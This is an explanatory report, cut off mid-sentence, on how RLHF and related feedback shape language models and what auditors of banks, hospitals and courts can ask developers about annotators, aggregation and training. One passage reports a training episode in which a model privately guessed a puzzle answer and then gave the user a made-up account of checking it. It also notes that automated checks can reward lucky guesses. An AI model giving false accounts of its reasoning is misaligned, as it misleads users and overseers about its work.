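# Explaining and answering for high-stakes decisions made with models trained on human feedback

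## How human feedback shapes a model, and what there is to explain

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model so that its outputs score well on a measure learned from human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developer, the organisation that trains the language model, then adjusts the language model to produce more answers of the kind those people chose. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 was an early landmark of the method, and developers still use RLHF, now alongside other kinds of feedback.

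When a bank, hospital or court (the "deployer") uses a model trained on human feedback in a decision, someone there may have to explain the model's output to the person it affects. This is harder than explaining a colleague's decision, because the judgements that shaped the model came from strangers who were looking at other questions, and people outside the developer can rarely inspect those judgements.

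### From a comparison to a score

Training begins with a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer first fine-tunes the base model on good answers written by people, which teaches it to follow instructions. But written answers are expensive, and qualities such as tact or caution have no single correct version to copy. Most people also find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. So the developer asks an annotator, a person whose judgement of model outputs is used in training, to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Each recorded choice is called a preference label.

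Liu and colleagues reproduce a label from PRISM, a public dataset. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa "as of my last update" and added that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The annotator preferred the longer answer. The reason may have been the name, the caution or the fuller tone, but the label records only the choice. A model trained on many such labels could learn to favor accuracy, hedging or length, and the labels alone may not be enough to tell which.

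The model that learns from the labels is the reward model. Developers often build it from a language model by replacing the final layer with one that outputs a single number, the score r. They fit the scores to the annotators' choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the predicted split is even. If A scores 0.405 higher than B, A is predicted to get 60% of choices, and if it scores 1.386 higher, 80%.

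The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so the labels cannot determine what a score means in absolute terms. An auditor who learns that an answer scored 4.2 cannot interpret that number without the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The formula also treats all annotators as if they shared one scale of value, although in practice they disagree.

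### Tuning against the score

The developer can now use the reward model to score any answer, including answers no annotator has read. In the classic procedure, the language model answers sample prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes that raise the probability of high-scoring ones. Without a check, the language model drifts towards answers that score well only because of the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, usually the version already fine-tuned on written answers. They measure this distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

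The best possible trade-off between score and penalty has an exact form:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The symbols are less forbidding than they look:

- x is the prompt, meaning everything the model receives, and y is one possible answer to it.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the tuned model gives answer y to prompt x.
- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, which researchers call the reference model.
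- r(x,y) is the reward model's score for that answer to that prompt.
- β sets the strength of the penalty. A large β holds the model close to its starting point, and a small β lets the score dominate.
- exp(…) means the number e raised to the power in brackets, and ∝ means "proportional to": compute the right-hand side for every possible answer, then divide each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

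Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model by rearranging this formula. The difference between two scores is now expressed by comparing the tuned model's probabilities with the starting model's. The developer puts that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the language model directly to the preference labels.

A DPO model still has an implied score for each answer, equal to β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Computing it requires both the starting model and the tuned one. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of these methods, the score is poorly calibrated for answers that the starting model would almost never give.

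The deployer influences the model's output through the prompt, x. When a loan officer asks the model for a recommendation, x contains the bank's standing instructions, the applicant's file and the officer's question. No annotator compared answers about this applicant. The reward model extended a pattern from the annotators' comparisons to answers it had never scored, tuning carried that pattern into the language model, and the language model then received a file it had not been trained on. Saying that annotators "preferred" the resulting recommendation means that it resembles answers they preferred, in respects that still have to be identified.

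### What happens to a 60:40 split

Suppose a hospital's model can end its summary of a patient's record with either a firm recommendation or a list of options and doubts. The starting model produces each ending half the time. Annotators who compared such endings split 60:40 in favour of the firm one.

Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the gap between the two scores gives ln(60/40) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. With β = 0.1, the tuning formula divides this gap by β to get 4.05, then raises e to that power. The odds of a firm ending become 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the tuned model ends firmly about 98% of the time.

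Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the general rule for two answers in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. The optimum is π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·p^(1/β), where p is the share of annotators who prefer y. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so tuning raises the annotators' shares to a power between 10 and 100. The table applies this rule to three splits among annotators, with the two answers equally likely before tuning.

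| Annotators' split | Majority's answer at β = 1 | at β = 0.1 | at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51:49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60:40 | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80:20 | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The firm ending appears in 98% of summaries because of a modest majority and a setting that an engineer chose. A doctor might mistake that frequency for consensus among annotators or a sign of strong evidence, but it doesn't measure how often the firm recommendation is correct. Slocum and colleagues expect this mechanism to produce overconfidence generally, because training pushes nearly all the probability onto one option whether or not it is right.

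These figures describe the theoretical optimum, which actual training may not reach, because the usual algorithms only approximate the best trade-off and a developer can stop them early. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) infer from public information that OpenAI has used early stopping. They argue that it reduces the distortion without removing it, because the training target is skewed and would be even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly. The figure for a real model with these labels could be well below 98%. The hospital can estimate it by running the same record through the model many times and counting how often each ending appears.

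Two studies suggest that the effect persists in practice, at least in small models. Slocum and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on a public set of preference labels and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. Across 100 stories, it kept using the same doctor's name and the same family relationship. Annotators are very unlikely to have had strong views about the names of fictional doctors. Xiao and colleagues measured the gap between the preferences in a reward model and the behaviour of the model tuned on it, then changed the penalty to one designed to match the reward model's proportions. The gap shrank by about 29% in one model and 41% in another, so the form of the penalty accounted for a good part of it, but not all.

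The formula is consistent with two explanations that seem to conflict. Both research groups blame the KL penalty, while *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* attributes the collapse onto a single answer to removing the penalty. With no penalty, the optimal model gives the majority's answer every time, even if the split is 51:49. A penalty of the usual size prevents that total collapse but is far too weak to preserve the proportions, and strengthening it also pulls the model back towards its starting behaviour. Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty in two, so that one setting controls the variety of answers and another controls closeness to the starting model.

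Whether the amplification does harm depends on why the 40% chose as they did, which the split alone doesn't show. If most of them misread the question or clicked carelessly, tuning has removed noise as a majority vote would, a benefit that Slocum and colleagues acknowledge. But if they were experienced clinicians who distrust firm conclusions drawn from thin records, tuning has nearly erased a medical opinion.

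The starting model matters as well. If the labels stay at 60:40 and β at 0.1, but the starting model ends firmly only one time in ten, the odds of a firm ending after tuning are about 6 to 1 (86%) instead of 58 to 1. If it ended firmly one time in a hundred, the probability after tuning would be 37%, and the model would usually end the way the minority of annotators preferred. The same labels can thus produce opposite habits in two models, which is a reason to be wary of any explanation that considers only the annotators.

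### Feedback from people, models, rules and programs

In 2026, models are rarely trained on human feedback alone. Liu and colleagues describe two extensions to the standard method. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judges the answers in place of a human annotator. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for instance by running code against a set of tests or comparing a number with the known solution. Developers also write down the values or rules they want a model to follow.

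Developers' own documents show that training combines several sources, but not how much each one counts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists synthetic data from other models among the training material. It describes the later stages of training as aimed at an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution, a public document. A short paragraph on human judgement states that Anthropic engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It doesn't give the number of workers or labels, or indicate how much the workers' choices count relative to the constitution. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November successor's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the account of training.

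OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), prepared under the EU's AI Act, lists conversations from products such as ChatGPT (subject to users' settings), synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, further synthetic data from specialised internal and outside models, and material that vendors and experienced professionals created. It does not mention preference labels or annotators. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model, published the day after the summary's date, credits better alignment to changes ranging from the composition of the pre-training data to "our grading during reinforcement learning". It does not specify whether people, models or programs did the grading.

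An AI judge can make a behaviour hard to trace to its source, because the judge has its own training history, which may include human labels from years earlier. Suppose annotators of an older model preferred confident answers. If that model then writes examples for its successor, or grades the successor's answers, it can pass on that preference even if none of the original labels are in the successor's training data. An investigator who searched only the new data would not find those labels and might wrongly rule out the annotators as the source.

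A written rule such as "be honest about uncertainty" affects training only once a person or a model has decided which of two answers satisfies it. Written rules look easier to explain because anyone can read a published constitution, but readers see only the aim of each rule, not the thousands of small interpretations made in applying it.

Automatic checks replace the annotator, but a person still has to write them. They also reward any output that passes. A program that checks only the final letter of a multiple-choice answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a worked solution, so training can make guessing more common even if nobody preferred it.

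The volume of training also makes a model hard to explain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes a review of roughly 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of reinforcement learning, across thousands of training environments. Software built on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, condensed the transcripts into summaries. Various Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, and a human examined the noteworthy claims directly. Even the developer, with complete access, knows its model's training largely through summaries that another model wrote. All these sources of feedback adjust the same internal numbers, and the finished model contains no record of which source caused which adjustment. Influence functions address this problem directly by estimating how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less, but they have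 had mixed success.

### Three questions that need separate answers

People who ask for an explanation of an AI decision may want to know why the model gave this output, why it behaves this way in general, or who must answer for the decision. A thorough reply to one of these questions can leave the other two unanswered, and much of the frustration with such explanations comes from getting a reply to a different question from the one asked.

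Suppose a model advises a bank to refuse a loan. An analyst removes an eight-month employment gap from the file, changes nothing else, and runs the model again, and it now recommends approval. If this happens often enough to rule out chance, the gap is a strong explanation for the refusal, and one the applicant can act on. But the analyst still doesn't know why the model treats employment gaps so severely. The bank's instructions may call for it, the base model may have learned this from its training text, or annotators may have favoured answers that sounded strict. Each cause needs a different fix, and testing one file can't show which is responsible.

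Asking the model to explain itself is not enough either. In one training episode that Anthropic reproduces, Claude Opus 5 was given a visual puzzle about folding a cube. Its private working text amounted to a guess that the usual answer to this kind of puzzle is B. In the text meant for the user, it presented B as the result of checking how the diagonals meet along the folded edges, but the working text contains no such check. Someone who read only the final answer would have gotten a clear, plausible and false account of why the output was B.

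Conversely, an explanation of a model's general behaviour can leave a single output unexplained. In the hospital example, knowing the 60:40 split, the β of 0.1, the even starting point, and that training reached the optimum would completely explain why the model favours firm endings. But if one patient's record were run through the model 1,000 times, with the software drawing each answer at random according to the model's probabilities, about 983 summaries would end firmly and 17 would not. If the patient's doctor received one of the 17, the general explanation would show only that such cases occur. It also wouldn't show which facts in the record shaped the recommendation itself, or whether the recommendation was sound.

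Measuring the model cannot settle who is responsible for a decision. A full causal history of the loan refusal would include the annotators, the engineer who chose β, the author of the bank's instructions and the officer who accepted the advice, but it would not show which of them had a duty to act differently, or which organisation has to pay, correct the record or give reasons. Those answers depend on law, contracts and professional roles, and they can be clear even when the model is poorly understood. A bank may owe an applicant reasons for a refusal whether or not it understands the software it used. A hospital that admits liability and compensates a patient has answered for the harm, even if the patient still does not know why the summary read as it did.

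Different parties also hold different parts of the evidence. To reconstruct a single output, an investigator needs the exact prompt, the model version and the settings used, all of which the deployer can supply if it saved them at the time. Anyone who can run the model many times can partly study its general behaviour. To explain where that behaviour came from, an investigator needs the labels, the reward model and the grading rules, which the developer holds along with any records of the people who did the judging.

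## Establishing whose judgements were used

A finished model contains no list of the people who judged its answers, so an auditor has to ask the developer about them. Many annotators work for outside data vendors, so the developer may have to ask the vendor. It helps to request specific records, since nobody can check a general description such as "experienced professionals".

### The records to ask for

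| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| A code for each annotator, attached to every label | Count the people involved, see whether a few of them produced most of the labels, and compare one person's answers over time |
| The instructions, in every version, with dates | Separate what annotators thought from what the developer told them to reward |
| Recruitment and screening | See whom the developer looked for and whom it turned away |
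| Expertise | Judge whether annotators could assess the answers in front of them |
| Pay and working conditions | Check whether haste or strain could have affected the labels |
| Individual labels, before aggregation | See how much annotators disagreed, and about what |
| The aggregation rule | Work out how several people's labels became one training label |

The codes need not reveal anyone's name. What matters is that the same person keeps the same code throughout.

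Some of these records are far more useful together. Suppose the hospital's auditor learns that annotators preferred firm endings by 60:40, and that halfway through the project the developer told them to prefer answers that commit to a recommendation. If the split was 45:55 before the change and 75:25 after it, the annotators themselves slightly preferred less firm endings, and the model's preference probably came from the developer. The shift could also have come from new annotators who joined at the same time. The auditor can check this by using the annotators' codes to look only at people who worked under both versions of the instructions.

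Instructions to annotators can be rules ("reject any answer that gives a dose without asking about kidney function") or broad standards ("prefer the more responsible answer"). In *Better pay, clearer guidance*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2025) contrast the two and argue that investing in guidance and pay improves accuracy. But accuracy presupposes a right answer. Where there isn't one, a detailed rule produces agreement by replacing the annotators' judgement with the rule-writer's.

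### What developers and data vendors publish

Very little of this is public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of a yearly survey of AI companies, scored 13 companies on 100 disclosures. Three of these concern people who produce new training data: who supplies the data, what instructions the suppliers receive, and the workers' pay, location and protections.

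The average total fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. The researchers had replaced or altered 91 of the 100 items and made several stricter, so part of the fall may be due to a harder test. The low average of 31% on the twelve items about how companies acquire data, which include the three on human work, is more informative. IBM scored 100% on these items, Google 33%, Anthropic 25% and OpenAI 8%, while Midjourney, Mistral and xAI scored zero.

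Even a perfect score would not give an auditor all the information needed to establish whose judgements were used. Companies can earn a point by explaining that they do not hold the information and naming the party that does. No item specifically covers annotator codes, individual labels or the aggregation rule.

According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI disclosed neither the sources of the new human-generated data for its o3 model nor the instructions for producing it. The company had disclosed more in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, which described how it screened annotators and quoted some of their instructions. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025), drawing on earlier research, reports that about half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi. Such figures do not establish who judged answers for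 a model released in 2026, and the 2026 documents from OpenAI and Anthropic do not provide that information.

The EU AI Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose models includes a standard documentation form. By late 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed the code in full, and xAI had signed part of it. But as Wan and colleagues point out, the code only encourages signatories to consider making their documentation public. A regulator may therefore be able to see information that a bank's auditor cannot, although the auditor can ask the developer for the completed form.

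Vendors are no easier to study. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, counts almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling, and reports that developers rarely disclose whether they use them or do the work in-house. Fairwork (2025), a project based at Oxford that assesses working conditions, gave the vendor Appen 4 out of 10 for its centre in the Philippines, after a staff survey and 14 interviews. Sama, which has sites in Kenya and Uganda, first earned no points in 2023, then reached 5 out of 10 after supplying more evidence and making 24 changes to its policies and practices, according to a follow-up report (Fairwork, 2025). Readers can't tell from these scores which models the workers helped to train, or whether poor conditions affected the labels.

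Finding and interviewing annotators is also difficult, because many have signed non-disclosure agreements. AFP (2025) interviewed a worker who said an employer had failed to pay her about $900 for three months' work, but could not name the employer because of such an agreement. The US union CWA objects to these restrictions. An auditor who needs interviews should therefore ask the developer and the vendor to release annotators from the agreements for that purpose.

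### What an annotator's judgement is for

Even with everything in the table, an auditor can't judge whether the developer chose suitable people without knowing what the developer wanted from them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the developer's own judgement, giving evidence about some fact, or exercising authority on behalf of the public.

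Two questions about a medical model's answers illustrate the difference. The first is whether a recommended dose is safe for a patient with failing kidneys. The second arises when an unconscious patient has left no instructions and the family asks what to do. Should the model recommend ending life support, argue against it, or only set out the options?

If annotators extend the developer's judgement, their job is to answer as its staff would if they had time to look at every case. The developer should recruit people who can do this, test them against answers its staff have already marked, and treat disagreement as error. This is at least a coherent policy for the life-support question, because the developer decides how its product handles a contested matter and remains responsible for the choice. It makes sense for the dose question only if the developer's staff know the pharmacology.

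Annotators who give evidence tell the developer something it doesn't know. For the dose, it needs pharmacists and kidney specialists. If they disagree, someone may be wrong, or the question may leave out something important, such as the patient's weight, and the developer should find out which. For life support, annotators can provide evidence of what a community believes, as in a poll. That requires a representative sample, and the developer should keep the proportions, because they are what it is trying to measure.

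Coyne thinks annotators can't give evidence of the right answer about life support if reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. Someone who believes that moral questions have correct answers, and that some people are better at finding them, might recruit experienced ethicists and treat their disagreements like those of the pharmacists. So the choice of annotators can depend on an unresolved philosophical question, even if the developer is unaware of it.

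Annotators with authority resemble a jury or a small legislature, in that their decision counts because of whom they represent. A vote cannot make a dose safe, so authority has no place in the first question. It suits the life-support question better, provided that the annotators are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions. The developer could not then remove annotators for disagreeing with its staff or with one another. It would need a fair way to settle disputes, and majority rule is the usual default, although a group that loses every vote may reasonably object.

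Few ordinary annotation projects could meet these conditions. A vendor's workers are people who applied, passed its tests and accepted its pay, and there is no reason to expect them to represent the public.

Screening records can show which purpose a developer pursued. Coyne places InstructGPT under the first account because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cutoff for applicants. Anthropic's researchers, in work published the same year, let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne reads this as a search for evidence. However, the researchers also discussed hard cases with annotators in a shared channel, which would have made the annotators' judgements less independent.

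If a developer advertises the independent judgement of experts or the public but removes annotators who depart from its own views, it keeps responsibility that it appears to have handed over. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering". An auditor can test for it by comparing the public description with the screening criteria. The instructions deserve the same scrutiny, because a request to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" does not tell annotators whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Different annotators may choose differently, and the labels will then mix these standards in a way nobody intended.

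A single answer can also raise several kinds of question. A reply to the family would probably contain a prognosis, which doctors can check, and a view about what to do, which doctors have no special authority to decide for everyone. One preference label covers both. Coyne recommends collecting separate judgements for separate qualities, each from suitable people. This costs more, and the developer still has to judge how much each quality counts.

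### How a majority vote shrinks a minority

The aggregation rule can change the balance of opinion before training begins. Suppose that, on every prompt, 60% of the population from which annotators come would choose answer A and 40% would choose answer B. If one randomly chosen person labels each prompt, B wins 40% of the labels. If three people vote and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, B needs at least two of the three votes. The chance of that is:

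3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

B's share of the labels has fallen to 35%. With five voters it is 32%, and with 101 it is about 2%. The loss comes from discarding the minority votes, and it happens even if nobody is careless or prejudiced. If the developer kept all five labels from each panel, B would still have 40% of them.

Tuning then enlarges the difference. With one annotator per prompt, the hospital's 60:40 split led to about 58 firm endings for every hedged one. With a majority vote of five annotators per prompt and the same settings, the ratio would be about 2,100 to one.

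For the question about the dose, the same arithmetic can help. If each annotator independently has a 60% chance of judging the dose correctly, a majority of five will be right 68% of the time. But if most annotators share a misconception and only 40% would judge it correctly, the majority will be right 32% of the time, and adding more annotators of the same kind will lower that figure further. Because the effect of voting depends on who votes, an auditor needs the records on expertise to assess the aggregation rule.

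An auditor cannot work out how much annotators disagreed from the majority labels alone. A file in which A won on 68% of prompts could have come from five-person panels drawn from a population split 60:40 on every prompt, or from panels that unanimously chose A on 68% of prompts and B on the rest. Annotators would have disagreed on most prompts in the first case and on none in the second, yet the files could be identical. An auditor with the individual labels could tell the two cases apart.

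### When one annotator gives different answers

All of this assumes that each annotator has a settled view to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often do not. Over decades, survey researchers have found that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that small changes in wording can alter their answers.

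The researchers examined two public datasets with scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, annotators scored models' answers; in PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored the harmfulness of prompts. The researchers looked for pairs of very similar items scored by the same person and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One PRISM annotator saw the same polite reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

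Those percentages are less reliable than the examples. In an appendix that covers many more PRISM pairs, the rate is 55%. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other in four of them, so some gap in scores was to be expected. In the other three pairs, which are a cleaner test, 29% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

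To find out whether inconsistency affects the overall verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues turned to a second measure. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator:

inconsistency ratio = variance of scores within a theme ÷ average variance of random batches of that person's scores

A ratio near 1 means that a person's scores on one theme are no more alike than scores picked at random. Most annotators had an average ratio below 1, so their scores on the same theme tended to be more alike than random scores.

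When the researchers removed annotators with high ratios, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They also report that the removal shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on the 100-point scale, but in their detailed results, 13.19 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half. If the two halves supplied equal numbers of scores, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. The 18.6% is also hard to reconstruct. In a simulation with five-person panels, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent annotators voted and 11 when only the less consistent ones did, but the paper does not connect these counts to the percentage.

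The direction of the effect matters more to an auditor than its exact size. The more consistent annotators tended to rate prompts as more harmful, so removing the others makes the dataset stricter. That might be an improvement, but a high ratio doesn't prove that an annotator was careless. An annotator who scores a question about the history of poisons low and a request for a recipe high will have widely spread scores within one theme, and may be the most discerning person on the project. If the annotators are meant to represent the public, removing the more permissive half also changes whom they represent.

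Developers can't avoid the problem by recruiting a particular type of person, because demographic, political, psychological and behavioural traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. In PluriHarms, the ratio varied more between themes than between people, so an annotator who is consistent on privacy may be inconsistent on self-harm.

Showing annotators some items twice, with at least 20 others in between, directly checks whether they answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-label project, at 50 cents a label, would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. For a lending or medical model, the repeated items should come from the same field as the model. The check will not catch an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring", because both answers will match.

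Nobody yet knows how much this affects a trained model. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators, or giving their labels less weight, would improve a reward model. They also acknowledge that choosing between two concrete answers, as annotators usually do in RLHF, can be easier than judging something in the abstract.

### Whether stress changes the labels

The work itself might also cause inconsistency. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that sustained stress could shift which answers annotators prefer. They set out a mechanism, five testable predictions and a plan for an audit and a pilot study, but do not claim to have shown that the effect exists.

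Suppose annotators choose the more comforting of two answers 50% of the time in ordinary conditions and 70% of the time under strain. If 30% of the labels come from people under strain, comforting answers will win 56% of the time. Collecting ten times as many labels in the same conditions would not bring the figure back to 50%, because the errors all favour comforting answers. Checking whether annotators agree might miss the problem, since colleagues under the same pressure could shift in the same direction.

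Most public evidence of psychological strain in this workforce comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where people may spend their days viewing disturbing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is less direct evidence about people who compare ordinary answers. Workers might move between the two kinds of task and carry the strain with them, but that also needs testing.

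The proposed audit looks for traces in the answers of publicly available models, such as how early and how strongly an answer validates the user's feelings. A positive result would be hard to interpret, because a model could also acquire that style if its developer asked for warmth or if calm annotators liked it.

A more direct test would compare the same person's choices on repeated items at the start and end of a shift, or before and after a week of distressing work. Preference datasets often include the time of each label and sometimes a code for the annotator, but they usually don't record workload, breaks or what the person had looked at earlier. A vendor that keeps schedules and task logs could run the comparison with its existing records if it had also shown annotators some items twice.

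## Finding out what the feedback rewards

An auditor who knows who the annotators were still has to find out what their choices taught the model. In the hospital example, somebody had already thought to compare firm endings with hedged ones, but real preference data are seldom sorted that way. A dataset can hold hundreds of thousands of pairs, the two answers in a pair differ in many ways, and annotators rarely record their reasons. The auditor therefore needs a way to find expressed preferences, which are the features of answers that predict which answer annotators chose, including features nobody thought to look for.

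### From pairs of answers to named features

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder to find out what feedback rewards. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a few active features, which people can often name. They first pass each answer in a pair through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of 1,536 numbers that reflects its content. They then subtract one answer's list from the other's. The result records how the two answers differ, but readers can't interpret any single number in it.

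The autoencoder learns to compress that record into 32 features and rebuild it from them, with only about four active for any one pair. Under this restriction, each feature tends to capture one recurring difference, such as the use of emojis. A positive value means answer A has more of it, a negative value means answer B does, and zero means the two answers don't differ in this respect.

Using 32 features is a judgement call. On Community Alignment, a public dataset of conversations about values, a set of 32 features included 24 distinct ones, while a set of 128 included 72 but had more near-duplicates. An auditor looking for something narrow, such as the treatment of employment gaps in loan files, might want the larger set.

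So far the method shows only what the annotators could choose between, without using their choices. Labels can't record a preference about something that never differed between the answers in a pair. If both answers in every pair treated employment gaps equally severely, the labels are not direct evidence that annotators wanted severity, and the auditor should look harder at the base model and the bank's instructions. How the pairs differ depends on how the developer produced the answers. PRISM drew them from 21 models, and its pairs differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, so its pairs differ more in substance.

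To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and writes a short description of how the two answers differ. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and, using only the description, marks which answer fits it better. Movva and colleagues correlate those marks with the feature's actual values. They try five descriptions for each feature, keep the one with the strongest correlation, and drop the feature if even that correlation could easily be due to chance. On average, about 20 of the 32 features remain.

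### What a coefficient means

The last step brings in the annotators' choices through a logistic regression, fitted for each feature:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count between the two answers, both rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The constant α allows for a general tendency to pick A, γ measures the effect of length, and β measures the effect of the feature. This β is not the penalty strength β in the tuning formula. Long answers often win, and many features, such as lists or detailed examples, tend to appear in longer answers. Including ℓ separates the feature's effect from that of length. An auditor who suspects that annotators rewarded length itself should also report γ.

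For a given difference in length, a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature multiplies the odds that annotators choose A by exp(β). The paper incorrectly describes this as multiplying the log-odds, which instead rise by β. With β = 0.405, the odds are multiplied by 1.5, so an answer's chance of being chosen rises from 50% to 60%, or from 80% to about 86%.

The same coefficient changes an answer's win rate, its predicted chance of being chosen, by different amounts depending on the starting rate. Movva and colleagues therefore also report the average change in win rate when an answer has more of the feature than its rival. Both measures describe the labels, and tuning can greatly amplify the preferences in those labels, as it did when the hospital's 60:40 split became 98%.

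### What public datasets reward

The researchers applied the method to seven public datasets, including PRISM, Community Alignment, LMArena (a website where users vote between two models' answers), HH-RLHF (Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers) and Reddit comments ranked by upvotes. They removed mathematics, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. This limits the method's use in medicine and lending. For example, it could show that annotators liked confident summaries of patients' records, but not whether they liked summaries with the correct dose.

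| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
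| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's circumstances | +1 |

Users of LMArena tended to vote against refusals, while the annotators behind HH-RLHF tended to choose them when the request was violent or illegal. The datasets also conflict over tone, since jokes help an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it on HH-RLHF. Developers often mix several datasets, so the labels used to train one model may conflict. An auditor who knows only that a developer used "public preference data" therefore knows very little about what its feedback rewards.

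The HH-RLHF result on uncertainty matters for the hospital. The feature combines honest doubt with evasion, and annotators may have disliked only the evasion. A reward model trained on their labels could still learn to give lower scores to both. Movva and colleagues note that earlier research found overconfidence in models trained on this dataset.

Such named features predict annotators' choices less well than an ordinary reward model trained on the same labels. On the five datasets for which the researchers report this comparison, the features had a mean AUC of 0.672, against 0.766 for the reward model. AUC is the chance that a predictor gives A a higher probability of winning in a pair that A won than in a pair that A lost. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, although annotators are too inconsistent for any predictor to reach 1. On average the features achieved 67% of the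 reward model's gain over guessing, but the share ranged from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF. An auditor of HH-RLHF who relied on the features would miss most of what a reward model can learn from it.

Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down their reasons, which the method did not use. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations mentioned at least one of the four features active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The model was told to ignore direction, so a feature about avoiding lists would match an explanation that praised a list. The features therefore often match what annotators had in mind, but the test doesn't confirm that each coefficient has the right sign.

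An average can also hide disagreement. Community Alignment keeps a code for each annotator, which let the researchers estimate coefficients for each person separately. Overall, annotators chose answers in lists over answers in paragraphs by a wide margin, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs, a preference that would have looked like noise without the codes.

### Changing the labels to see what happens

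Movva and colleagues used the votes against refusals on LMArena to test whether an expressed preference shapes a reward model. In the pairs where the refusal feature is strongest, one answer usually refuses a request for toxic or sexual content and the other complies, and users almost always chose the one that complied. The researchers swapped the winner and the loser in up to 1,000 of these pairs, trained a reward model on the altered labels, and scored it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether reward models can pick the best answer to a prompt.

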